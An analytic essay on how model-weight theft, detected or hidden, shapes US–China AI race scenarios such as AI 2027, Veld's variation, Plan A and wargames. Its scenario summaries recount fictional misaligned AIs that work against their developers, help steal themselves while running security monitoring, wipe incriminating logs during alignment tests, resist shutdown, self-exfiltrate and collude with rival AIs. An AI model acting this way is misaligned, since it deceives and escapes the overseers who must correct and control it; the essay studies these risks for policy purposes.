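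OpenBrain's two-month lead lasts about two months and is gone by December anyway. The AI Futures Project writes that OpenBrain "burned their lead" to rebuild on a safer design. Its advantage now is that it has five times as many chips as China. Chips matter more than they used to, because AIs do all the research on both sides and a few brilliant people can no longer make up for a shortage. China fears it will soon be hopelessly behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but neither side trusts the other to comply, and nothing happens.

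Sabotage also helps OpenBrain. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December, partly because DeepCent has to test its training data repeatedly in case somebody has poisoned it. China attacks too, but OpenBrain loses less time. By February 2028 the Americans are slowing China by 40%, and OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150. It isn't clear whether the 150 already accounts for the sabotage. If it doesn't, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, less than half of OpenBrain's.

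OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 250 in November 2027 if it races, but only 200 in February 2028 if it slows down. The safer design therefore delays it by a little over three months, which is longer than its entire lead. Without the merger and the sabotage, OpenBrain would probably have come out of the slowdown behind China. These two measures are enough to protect its position, even though China stole its best model a year earlier, because the theft gave China the model's weights but no chips.

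The race still limits how careful both companies can be. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that doesn't work. In April 2028 some OpenBrain researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, a superintelligent model that is about to design its own successors. OpenBrain doesn't give them more time because DeepCent is close behind.

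In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's power, so Safer-4 and the Americans who control it get most of them. DeepCent-2 is willing to let the US overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of those resources. Around 2030 China's own AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and it falls. China's leaders lose everything in the race ending too, including whatever the theft gained them in 2027.

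### Decisions that rest on knowing the gap

US leaders in both endings have a fairly accurate idea of how far behind DeepCent is, because they know about the theft and American intelligence has been on high alert since. Several of the story's largest decisions depend on that estimate.

| Decision | What US leaders believe |
|---|---|
| Keep using Agent-4 (September, and October in the race ending) | DeepCent is two months behind |
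| Refuse the pause treaty (race, November 2027) | The US is winning |
| Merge the US developers' compute (slowdown, November 2027) | The gap is closing |
| Try to win outright instead of making a deal (slowdown, February 2028) | The US is pulling ahead |
| Refuse more time to check Safer-4 (slowdown, April 2028) | DeepCent is close behind |

In both endings, the committee's estimate of the US lead over China is about right when the committee uses it. If the theft had gone undetected, the committee would have based its arguments on an overestimate of that lead.

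From September, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, including monitoring for suspicious traffic, so the company relies on a misaligned system to report the next theft. Intelligence officials had already worried in August that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign power. The AI Futures Project thinks an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because the AI would do better to stay where people trust it. In the race ending, the problem gets worse once Agent-5 is advising the government, because officials then learn about China partly from a system that benefits when they fear China.

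### Whether the endings would split without the theft

The AI Futures Project offers no version of the story without a theft, so this too is inference. The story would probably still split into two endings, because the split starts from a leaked memo and from evidence about Agent-4 that reasonable people interpret differently, neither of which involves China. The Oversight Committee would probably still exist too. The theft brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain, but the White House sets up the committee because it worries about misalignment, job losses and the company's growing power.

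Without the theft, DeepCent would be three to six months behind, and the odds of each ending would change. Opponents of a pause would lose some of their best argument, and only two votes separate the endings. But a larger lead wouldn't necessarily make the leaders want to slow down. In the race ending, they refuse a treaty because they are ahead, and some of them would lose power by slowing down, whatever China did.

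Without the theft, the slowdown ending would change more than the race ending would. If the safer design still set OpenBrain back a little over three months, the company would have ended up level with DeepCent at worst, and perhaps almost three months ahead. The President would have had less reason to take over the other companies' compute, and the researchers who begged for more time in April 2028 might have got some.

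### Objections to the story's China

Many readers thought *AI 2027* underrated China, given its talent, power supply and success with DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project replies that compute outweighs all of these. China may eventually have two to four times as much research talent as the US. But in the project's model of AI takeoff, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, speed up progress only about 25 times, because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The project also expects the US to find enough electricity through 2028.

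It concedes that the argument depends on timing. China may make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, and if AI doesn't take off until then, China will be in a strong position.

Chinese readers could have tested the story's account of their government, but the first Chinese coverage did little of that. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey of articles, videos and posts from the first few days after publication, found that many of them left out China, DeepCent and the race.

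*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a short online post, objects that the scenario's compute forecast almost ignores Chinese production. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does estimate world production from bottlenecks in the global supply chain, but the scenario itself counts Huawei's chips, which supply more than half of the computing power China adds in the year to mid-2026. The AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs about twice the silicon area to match Nvidia's performance and still relies on Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory.

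AI 2027 may overstate China's share of the world's AI computing power, which it puts at 12% in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling, though its count leaves out some chips. If 5% is closer to the truth, even a fully centralised DeepCent would have a quarter of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027 instead of half, and would gain less from a stolen model.

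ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that China can build competitive models with less compute, because even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. If so, the gap might have been small without any theft. But the article accepts that a shortage of compute leaves China less able to deploy AI widely and to try many approaches at once. Those uses are the important ones in *AI 2027*, where whoever can run the most AI researchers and experiments moves fastest.

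Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has since described the race differently on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. Alexander thinks China's leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. In his view, they plan to stay a year or two behind, partly by using smuggled chips and stolen technology, and to win by getting slightly worse AI into factories and drones sooner.

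With a gap like that in October 2027, the main argument against a pause would no longer hold, because OpenBrain could spend three months on a safer model and still be at least nine months ahead. Centralisation explains part of the difference, since it can shrink a large advantage between countries to two to one between their leading projects, and China had not merged its AI projects as of August 2026. But the measured gap between the two countries' best public models has averaged about seven months, well short of Alexander's range. If he is nevertheless right about the gap, a theft would be worth more than in the story, because it would erase a year or more of lead instead of a few months.

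## A scenario with one detected theft and one undetected theft

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on AI 2027, China steals a model from OpenBrain twice in 2027. The US government knows about the theft of Agent-2 and tightens security, but it never learns about the theft of Agent-4. AI 2027 itself has no version in which China copies OpenBrain's weights unnoticed. The variation is the closest thing in print to a comparison between a detected theft and an undetected one, although the two thefts differ in much more than detection.

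Steven Veld wrote the scenario as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and the AI Futures Project published it on its blog on 11 January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible. Veld makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. He also makes the US government somewhat more competent, but it still misses the theft of Agent-4.

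### Agent-2, which Washington knows about

Early in 2027, DeepCent is more than six months behind the Americans. China learns what Agent-2 can do from its spies in all the leading US companies, then has its hackers steal the model. Veld describes the theft as "not subtle" and leaves out the early-morning alarm that appears in AI 2027. Only the US government's response shows that it knows about the theft. It adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies and writes new security requirements into their contracts.

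In AI 2027, the extra staff go only to OpenBrain. Covering all three companies makes sense in a close race, because otherwise a thief who can't get back into OpenBrain could steal from a company one month behind it. The companies comply but still put capabilities first, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two. The story mentions no retaliatory cyberattacks and no military moves around Taiwan. DeepCent fine-tunes its copy of Agent-2 and prepares to release it as Deep-1.

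By September, Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, but the story mentions no successful theft since Agent-2's. The new security may be the reason, though Veld doesn't say so.

### Agent-4, which it doesn't

As in AI 2027, Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain. It expects the company may discover this and shut it down, so it plans to leave. It could copy itself out, but then it would have little computing power, no alibi if OpenBrain caught it, and no powerful allies. If Chinese hackers steal it, it gets all three. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for much of its cybersecurity, so Agent-4 lets the next theft attempt succeed and hides the evidence.

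The hackers use roughly the same approach as they did for Agent-2 and don't know they had help. Both governments are wrong about what happened in early October. The US government thinks the US is still the only country with Agent-4, and the Chinese government thinks its hackers got past OpenBrain's defences without help.

The theft of Agent-2 may have made the undetected theft easier. In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity because the model is a superhuman hacker and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. Knowing that China has already stolen Agent-2 is a strong reason for the company to give the job to its best hacker. If OpenBrain reasons the same way in Veld's version, its response to the detected theft helps cause the undetected one.

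At DeepCent, Deep-1 already runs most of the research and the security. The staff give it Agent-4 to study and tell it to watch out for American trickery. But Deep-1 is also misaligned and secretly agrees to work with Agent-4. The two AIs spread copies of themselves through DeepCent's research, and Agent-4 supplies algorithmic insights that make Deep-1 far more capable.

### What Washington decides without knowing

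On 10 October a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's internal memo about Agent-4. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment under Department of Energy supervision. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developer. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, including its role in its own theft, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous.

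Apart from its effect on the American lead, the undetected theft deprives OpenBrain of the best evidence it could have had about its own model. Proof that Agent-4 had helped a foreign government steal its weights would have settled the question the tests were meant to answer.

Federal leaders then have to decide whether to shut Agent-4 down. Continuing at full speed would win the race with China if the model is safe, and shutting it down could lose the race. If the model is misaligned, neither country would win. The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and OpenBrain terminates every copy it has. Other copies of Agent-4 are still at work throughout DeepCent, so the United States loses its most capable model while China keeps using it.

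The truth might not have changed the decision. Some officials would surely have argued that the US couldn't give up a model China was using, and others that a misaligned AI in both countries made a joint shutdown urgent. Washington starts considering a mutual pause at this stage, but it doesn't know that both countries have the same dangerous model, a fact that would have been its strongest argument in Beijing.

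China's leaders have to judge the American test results from a redacted public report, because the full version goes to the White House and selected congressional committees. If Washington had known about the theft, it could have shown Beijing the full report. Deep-1 helps Chinese experts read the public results and steers them towards doubt. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, because Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, is nearly as good. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to computers in other countries.

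By early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. Its intelligence services see that DeepCent's model is vastly better than Deep-1 was less than two months earlier, but they don't know why. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. Elaris assigns more than 300,000 automated researchers to improve Elara-3 and uses a fifth of its computing power for alignment and control.

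This decision depends on the size of the gap, and the agencies' estimate of it is now roughly right. Officials in Washington are wrong about their lead for only about a month, but they remain unaware of the cause for much longer, which could still distort their planning. If they credit the jump to China's own research, they would expect more jumps like it and see no reason to re-examine OpenBrain's security. Knowing about the theft would lead them to ask how it happened, and they would soon suspect the model that had been guarding the network.

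On 5 November Agent-4 arranges for its weights to appear on public websites. The US government now knows that the weights got out of OpenBrain, but nobody in the story investigates when or how. The President instead threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. He also offers other countries a share of 15% of America's AI compute and access to Elara-3 if they let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a signature that identifies the model.

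Veld is very unsure whether such fingerprinting would work against an AI as capable as Agent-4. Even if it did, the auditors would be looking for running copies, and DeepCent has frozen its own. The story doesn't name China among the countries that accept or refuse inspections.

In December, with the world close to war, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 and offer a settlement. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the US and its allies. Elara-3 reports the full conversation to the White House, which accepts. The US government now knows that the two AIs are allies, but the story never shows it learning that their alliance began with a theft. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government. Deep-2 also owes much of its ability to the stolen model, so the undetected theft still affects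 the terms after the US has narrowly regained the lead.

### What else differs between the two thefts

| | Agent-2 | Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| When China takes it | Early 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| Ability | Useful research assistant | Better than any human at AI research |
| Attitude to OpenBrain | Not working against it | Working against it |
| Role in the theft | None | Lets it happen and hides it |
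| AI at DeepCent that can learn from it | Nothing comparable | Deep-1 |
| American use afterwards | OpenBrain builds Agent-3 from it | OpenBrain shuts it down within weeks |
| American response to the theft | More security at three companies | None |

The two thefts differ in so many ways that the scenario can't show how much of the trouble in November comes from not knowing about the second one. It doesn't include an undetected theft of Agent-2 or a detected theft of Agent-4 for comparison. If OpenBrain had noticed the theft of Agent-4 at once, DeepCent would still have had the weights, and the two AIs would probably still have joined forces. The US might still have shut Agent-4 down, with better evidence. It would then have fallen behind at about the same time, but with an extra month's warning and a reason to talk to Beijing. On this reading, the theft and the shutdown cause most of the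 damage, and not knowing about the theft makes it somewhat worse.

The story is also weak evidence about how easily a theft can stay hidden, because a superhuman accomplice helps hide this one. Human spies might manage without such help. Kokotajlo says security experts at the major labs tell him the labs are probably "penetrated by the CCP already", according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with him. That is a working assumption and doesn't show that anyone has taken weights.

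Veld's four takeaways from the story concern close races, the advantages of aligned and misaligned AIs, how values persist, and cooperation. He didn't write it to study detection. In his comments on the story, Kokotajlo admits he hadn't carefully considered what would happen if China stole Agent-4 and gave it to Deep-1 to study. He finds the later events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises he helps run.

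### Can a jump in capability reveal a theft?

The American agencies in Veld's story see the jump but miss the theft behind it. A real intelligence service could easily do the same, because a rival can leap ahead without stealing any weights. The rival might have stolen know-how instead. RAND warns that leaked algorithmic insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. Or the rival might have made the progress itself, using its own AI researchers. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 in August in AI 2027, so two months of its work produce 20 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research.

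According to a footnote in AI 2027, Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's computing power. A rival with half as much computing power would need about six weeks. An analyst who saw a jump in capability in just under two months therefore couldn't use training time to rule out that the rival had trained a similar model itself, provided it had a similar design.

Gradual catching up is even weaker evidence of theft, because ordinary research and distillation could also produce it. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one by March 2026. The gap had been closing for about three years.

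The inference weakens as AI speeds up research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 10% chance that the rival has stolen the leader's model. A jump of the size observed would happen 50% of the time with theft and 10% of the time without it. After seeing the jump, the analyst should put the chance of theft at about 36%. Now suppose the rival's own AIs are good enough that such a jump happens 30% of the time without theft. The same jump then raises the estimate to only about 16%. So an analyst learns less from a jump late in a race, when a hidden theft would matter most.

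An analyst could learn more from the exact performance and quirks of the rival's new model than from the size of the jump. A stolen model that the thief has just got running should perform about as well as the victim's and have the same quirks. If the rival's new model closely matched one that the victim had never released, the match would be hard to explain except by theft.

This test is unreliable in Veld's story because DeepCent's best model is an improved Deep-1, not a copy of Agent-4. Deep-1 is itself a version of Agent-2, so analysts who found traces of OpenBrain's work in DeepCent's model could attribute them to the theft they already knew about and miss the other one.

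### AI 2027 with the theft of Agent-2 hidden

The AI Futures Project hasn't written this version, so its events are inferred. In it, China copies Agent-2 in February 2027, as in AI 2027, but OpenBrain's traffic monitor raises no alarm and no American learns of the theft before the October vote on Agent-4. Several events in AI 2027 would then have no cause, but others would probably still happen.

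| Event in AI 2027 | If nobody notices the theft |
|---|---|
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team in February | Drops out, or happens later for another reason |
| American cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation | Drops out |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan | Drops out in February |
| OpenBrain closes outside connections, so that copying Agent-3 would take over three months | Drops out in spring |
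| American spies go on high alert for another theft | Drops out in spring |
| New security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract | Stays, because the President adds them before the theft |
| Further limits on connections and wiretaps on employees in August | Stays, because the speed of AI progress prompts them |

The open connections and the people with access matter much more than the missing retaliation, because retaliation achieves little in the original scenario. Dean expects the number of employees with access to the most important secrets to fall by 90% in 2027, partly because of the theft and partly because AI takes over research. Without a known theft, the cut would depend on automation alone and might come later, leaving more spies in place for longer.

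#### A theft of Agent-3

China's planners expect OpenBrain to detect the theft, so they would first have to work out that it hadn't. Weeks without an American reaction would suggest that the theft had gone unnoticed, but the silence could also be a trap. Once the planners believed they were safe, they would want Agent-3, which OpenBrain has from March. At the speed of the February theft, China could copy Agent-3's ten terabytes in less than seven hours.

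But a second theft could expose the first, and a thief with secret access has more to lose than one whose victim has already tightened security, so the thief has a reason to wait for a better version. With Agent-3, OpenBrain works four times as fast in March and ten times as fast in June. New limits on connections would make it risky to wait past August, and Agent-4 doesn't arrive until September. A theft of Agent-3 in early summer therefore seems more likely than a theft of Agent-4, unless Agent-4 helps, as it does in Veld's story.

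#### A slowdown chosen on a false lead

If the committee believed OpenBrain's lead was four or six months rather than two, it would find it easier to pause Agent-4. But the safer design sets OpenBrain back by more than its actual lead.

The false belief could do more harm after the vote, because a President who thought the lead was safe might put off giving OpenBrain the other American companies' chips. An undetected theft would then make a slowdown more likely while delaying the measure that lets America slow down without losing the race.

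All this depends on how US leaders know that DeepCent is two months behind, which AI 2027 doesn't explain. In this version, they would overestimate their lead if they inferred it from the theft. If they learned it by spying on DeepCent's models, they would estimate the gap about correctly without knowing its cause. In Veld's story, the agencies notice DeepCent's jump within about a month, whereas in this version DeepCent would have to hide its progress for eight months. It could keep its best model in-house, but a mistaken belief about the lead lasting from February to October still seems less likely than one created by a second theft shortly before the vote.

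The race ending would probably change less, because its leaders treat any lead as a reason to continue. If they believed their lead was larger, they might refuse the treaty with more confidence.

#### What could still give the theft away

The wiretaps that catch the last spy in August might also catch the insider who helped steal Agent-2, willingly or not, and investigators could then trace the theft. The DeepCent engineers who get Agent-2 running would also know where it came from, and any one of them could tell an American agent. If DeepCent released the model, OpenBrain could compare it with its own.

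Dean expects Chinese developers to isolate and monitor their staff much more strictly once they have the stolen weights, mainly because they fear sabotage. American analysts might notice the change and ask what DeepCent had acquired that was worth so much protection. But they could easily attribute it to China's move of its AI work to a guarded site, which is already under way.

China might also disclose the theft to get the pause treaty that the Americans refuse in the race ending. If the General Secretary showed the Americans that he had Agent-2, and perhaps Agent-3, he might persuade them that their lead is smaller than they believe. But disclosure would end his access to OpenBrain and might provoke retaliation, so he would probably disclose the theft only if he expected to lose the race without a pause.

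## Theft, and its absence, in other published scenarios

Three other works on the US–China AI race treat weight theft differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, a deal between the two governments that would lock the best models' weights in jointly inspected data centres and make almost all AI research public. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition could stand in 2028, and nobody steals weights in either. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns that a theft at the wrong moment would erase the American lead.

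The table compares them with AI 2027 and Veld's variation on it.

| Scenario | What the thief takes, and when | Who finds out, and how soon | What the victim does | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Agent-2, February 2027 | OpenBrain, the same morning, then the White House | Tightens security, attacks DeepCent | Falls from six months to two by August |
| Veld's variation, Agent-2 | Agent-2, early 2027 | Washington, at an unstated time | Tightens security at three companies | Shrinks from more than six months |
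| Veld's variation, Agent-4 | Agent-4, October 2027 | Nobody on the US side | Nothing | China is ahead by early November |
| Plan A | Weights locked away, research public | Inspectors and AIs from both countries keep watch | Bargains, or destroys compute | An agreed limit on AI replaces it |
| Anthropic, US far ahead | No weights | – | – | 12 to 24 months and growing |
| Anthropic, neck and neck | No weights, but model outputs and chips | Mostly known since 2026 | Too little | A few months |
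| *Situational Awareness* | Weights of an AI that can do AI research | A warning, not a plotted event | – | Vanishes |

### Who finds out

AI 2027 and Veld's variation together describe three thefts of model weights. The US side learns of two of them, but only AI 2027 explains how it finds out (through a traffic monitor).

No one should use two out of three as a detection rate, because one story is a variation on the other and together they are closer to one opinion than to three separate observations.

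At least one real developer seems to have relied on a much cruder test than a traffic monitor. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department, told the Washington Times (2024) about a security official at an AI lab. According to an insider Harris had spoken to, the official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The anecdote is second-hand at best. In Veld's story, this test would catch only the theft that Washington already knows about, because DeepCent prepares to release its version of Agent-2 but keeps Agent-4 in-house.

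### Catching up without anyone's weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its two scenarios to show what American policy could change. If the US tightens its controls on chips and distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and China doesn't have capabilities similar to the newest American ones until 2029 or 2030. If the US doesn't act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, even though China still makes few advanced chips.

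In that second case, distillation closes much of the gap. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, benefit from poorly enforced controls on chipmaking equipment, and buy chips under looser rules. They use American models for their own AI research as customers who don't have a copy of the weights.

Most of this activity is visible. Developers can watch for distillation, although the people doing it use thousands of fraudulent accounts to hide. Smuggling is harder to see, but Anthropic calls China's evasion of the export controls "an open secret" and cites a prosecution over servers worth $2.5 billion. In this scenario, the US loses most of its lead because it doesn't act on this information.

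The absence of theft is odd, because Chinese hackers in the same scenario have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Anthropic doesn't explain why they wouldn't also go after the AI companies.

A theft would matter more in the scenario that Anthropic prefers, because it could erase a lead of up to two years instead of a few months. China would also have lost the easier ways of catching up by then. So the policies that produce the large lead also give China its strongest reason to steal weights. Anthropic's three recommendations cover chips, distillation and the export of American AI, but not the protection of weights.

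Anthropic could reply that a thief would still be short of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times China's compute. It also argues that the experiments that lead to better algorithms need compute, so the American lead should grow again after a theft. This is a good reason to think the damage would be temporary, but it is less reassuring if the theft comes just before AI starts to do most of the research, when a few months could matter a great deal.

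The value of a theft also depends on how fast the best models are improving. *The Plateau* is one of a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. In it, a shortage of data holds back progress, and by 2027 the interesting work has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. A thief in that scenario would gain little by copying the largest model.

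### Losing a lead without knowing it

In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading American labs could barely stop amateurs. He complained that they measured themselves against "random tech startups" when they would soon face the full effort of China's Ministry of State Security. He cared much less about the theft of GPT-4 than about the theft of the first models able to automate AI research, because a country that stole one could start its own runaway progress even if it had been far behind.

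Aschenbrenner also contrasted a lead of two years with one of two months, in a passage reprinted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. He thought a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that fear of China would almost certainly make the US race. AI 2027 came out ten months later and gave OpenBrain a two-month lead at the moment its committee votes.

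In a milder version of the argument, Anthropic says that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

In both arguments, the harm comes from people reacting to a small lead, so it depends on them knowing the lead is small. Suppose a theft erases a two-year lead. If the US finds out, it races, as Aschenbrenner feared. If it doesn't find out, American companies carry on with the safety work they had planned around that lead. They are more careful than they would have been had they known, but they no longer have the lead that was meant to give them time for this work.

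Whether the hidden or the detected theft is worse depends on the main danger. If it is that an American company will build a misaligned AI in a hurry, the hidden theft does less harm, at least for a while. The detected theft is better if the main danger is that China will reach superintelligence first, or reach it carelessly, because the US can respond. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic worry about both dangers, so their arguments don't settle which theft is worse.

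### Whether Plan A depends on nothing having been stolen

Plan A is a recommendation for delaying superintelligence to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without drastic action. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the exercise has America make only good choices, while every other country behaves realistically and cheats when it benefits from cheating.

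The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. They allow AI to improve up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at models about as good as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040 the governments are confident enough to go further.

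Security around those models is much stricter than at OpenBrain. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch what the models do. Not even researchers can see the weights, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of METR, which assesses risks from AI models. That would remove the insider access that China uses to steal weights in AI 2027.

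"Decades" is a strong claim, but like the upload limit in AI 2027, it depends on how much data a thief has to take. Taking ten terabytes over twenty years means averaging about 16 kilobytes a second, and twenty years is 80 times as long as the three months in AI 2027's limit. If a thief could compress what mattered into two terabytes, the theft would take four years. The expert-level models run from the mid-2030s to about 2040, so the copy might still arrive in time to be useful.

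#### A margin instead of a lead

Plan A publishes the research that spies would otherwise steal. A METR employee points out that the US would lose much of its lead over China this way. Theft can't take away the part of the lead that the US has already given up deliberately.

But the plan relies on an estimate that would be wrong if a theft went undetected. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips and assumes China uses the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. The governments therefore have about ten years to solve alignment.

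Stolen weights could shorten that considerably. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan, quotes the AI Futures Project as saying that the best weights stay closed, even though the research is public, because a secret project could use them to attempt an intelligence explosion. Without a slowdown, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months. A project with few chips would need longer, but it could skip much of the decade. If nobody noticed the theft, the governments would keep working to the old deadline.

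Inspectors probably couldn't find stolen weights, which fit on a few drives. They have a much better chance of finding the chips needed to run the model on a large scale, and most of the effort in Plan A goes into that. Any model China steals before the deal is also weaker than those of the mid-2030s, which are built only once the secure data centres exist. So for its first few years, Plan A depends mostly on knowing where the chips are. Once expert-level models exist, it also depends on keeping their weights from being stolen.

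A secret project could also learn from the models' outputs, because people all over the world can use the models. The plan therefore calls for publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research. A secret project would then learn less from them about AI research, the subject that matters most, though it could still learn other things.

#### Suspicion, and getting China to sign

If one government suspected a theft and the other denied it, the plan would give them few options between arguing and catastrophe. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each can seize the other's if the deal fails. The owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point.

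Its author also compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would depend more on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. A suspected theft of weights would be at least as hard to prove, and neither president is likely to destroy a large part of both economies over it.

Reaching a deal depends on who is ahead. The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because in 2029 China is well behind and has far fewer chips. The review puts the current American lead at perhaps eight months and says that it may not grow and that China may not see it as a threat. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the US would have more.

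If China stole the weights before 2029 without being detected, it would know that it had nearly caught up and could more safely refuse the deal, while Washington would still think it was winning and see no need to offer much. A detected theft could make the deal more likely by frightening the Americans, provided it didn't ruin relations first.

The plan's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives 3% to 15% and adds that, by the writers' own estimate, a deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years. If it collapsed, the race would resume, and a model secretly copied in the meantime could determine who started ahead.

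Some alternatives to Plan A depend much more on knowing about thefts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the AI Futures Project's other plans, including Plan C, "Burn the Lead", which is roughly what happens in AI 2027. In Plan C, the leading country uses its head start to make its AI safer. This only works if the country still has a head start, so a hidden theft does more damage to Plan C than to Plan A.

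### Why the thefts in stories get noticed

A detected theft gives a writer plenty to describe, because the President has to decide whether to retaliate, the company has to tighten its security, and the rival has to worry about what comes next. If the victim doesn't notice the theft, it carries on as before, and the writer can only move the story to Beijing or wait until the damage shows.

Veld makes the stolen model an accomplice, which gives the reader a character to follow who knows what happened. Human spies could fill the same role, but they would have to stay in the story for months with little to do except avoid attention.

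Convenience is at most part of the explanation. AI 2027 evidently includes hidden thefts where they seemed plausible, since its spies steal algorithmic secrets unnoticed for years. The needs of the plot seem to better explain how quickly the alarm is raised, because Dean's supplement would have allowed a delay of up to a month.

Policy writers have a different reason to prefer observable incidents, which is that they can document them. Anthropic can count fraudulent accounts and point to court cases, but nobody knows how many thefts have gone unnoticed.

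Anthropic's interests may explain why the paper has no scenario in which hackers steal Claude's weights. Such a scenario would have raised the question of how well Anthropic protects them, and perhaps of whether the government should set the standard. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict, and it would profit from the exports it wants the government to promote. It published the paper on 14 May 2026, around the time that a House committee advanced a bill on chipmaking equipment, as Fudan University noted in an account of that period. Theft may also be absent because the paper is about chips and distillation.

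The AI Futures Project is openly campaigning for Plan A, so it has a reason to make the safeguards look sufficient, though it does assume a secret Chinese project from the start. Aschenbrenner had the opposite incentive, because making a theft look catastrophic strengthened his case that the government should treat AI labs like defence projects. He had also founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, which stood to do well if investors came to share his view of how soon advanced AI would arrive and how powerful it would be.

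## Theft in wargames with human players

In a wargame, the players decide whether to steal a model, but the facilitator usually decides whether the victim finds out. Wargames are therefore better evidence of how often people try to steal models and how they react to thefts than of how often victims notice them.

The fullest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Theft was common, and the victims often learned of it only near the end of the game. In AI 2027, by contrast, an alarm goes off the same morning.

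### How Intelligence Rising works

The game started in 2017 as a role play with almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 players. Players negotiated, then chose private and public actions, which could be almost anything, including espionage. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with a random number generator, and told the result either to the team concerned or to everyone in an update at the start of the next turn. Anything still secret came out in a debriefing after the game, so a team could finish playing without knowing that a spy had stolen its research.

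Later versions have firmer rules. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for new players, describes four teams: the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour each. The United States holds an election every second round, so each round represents two years.

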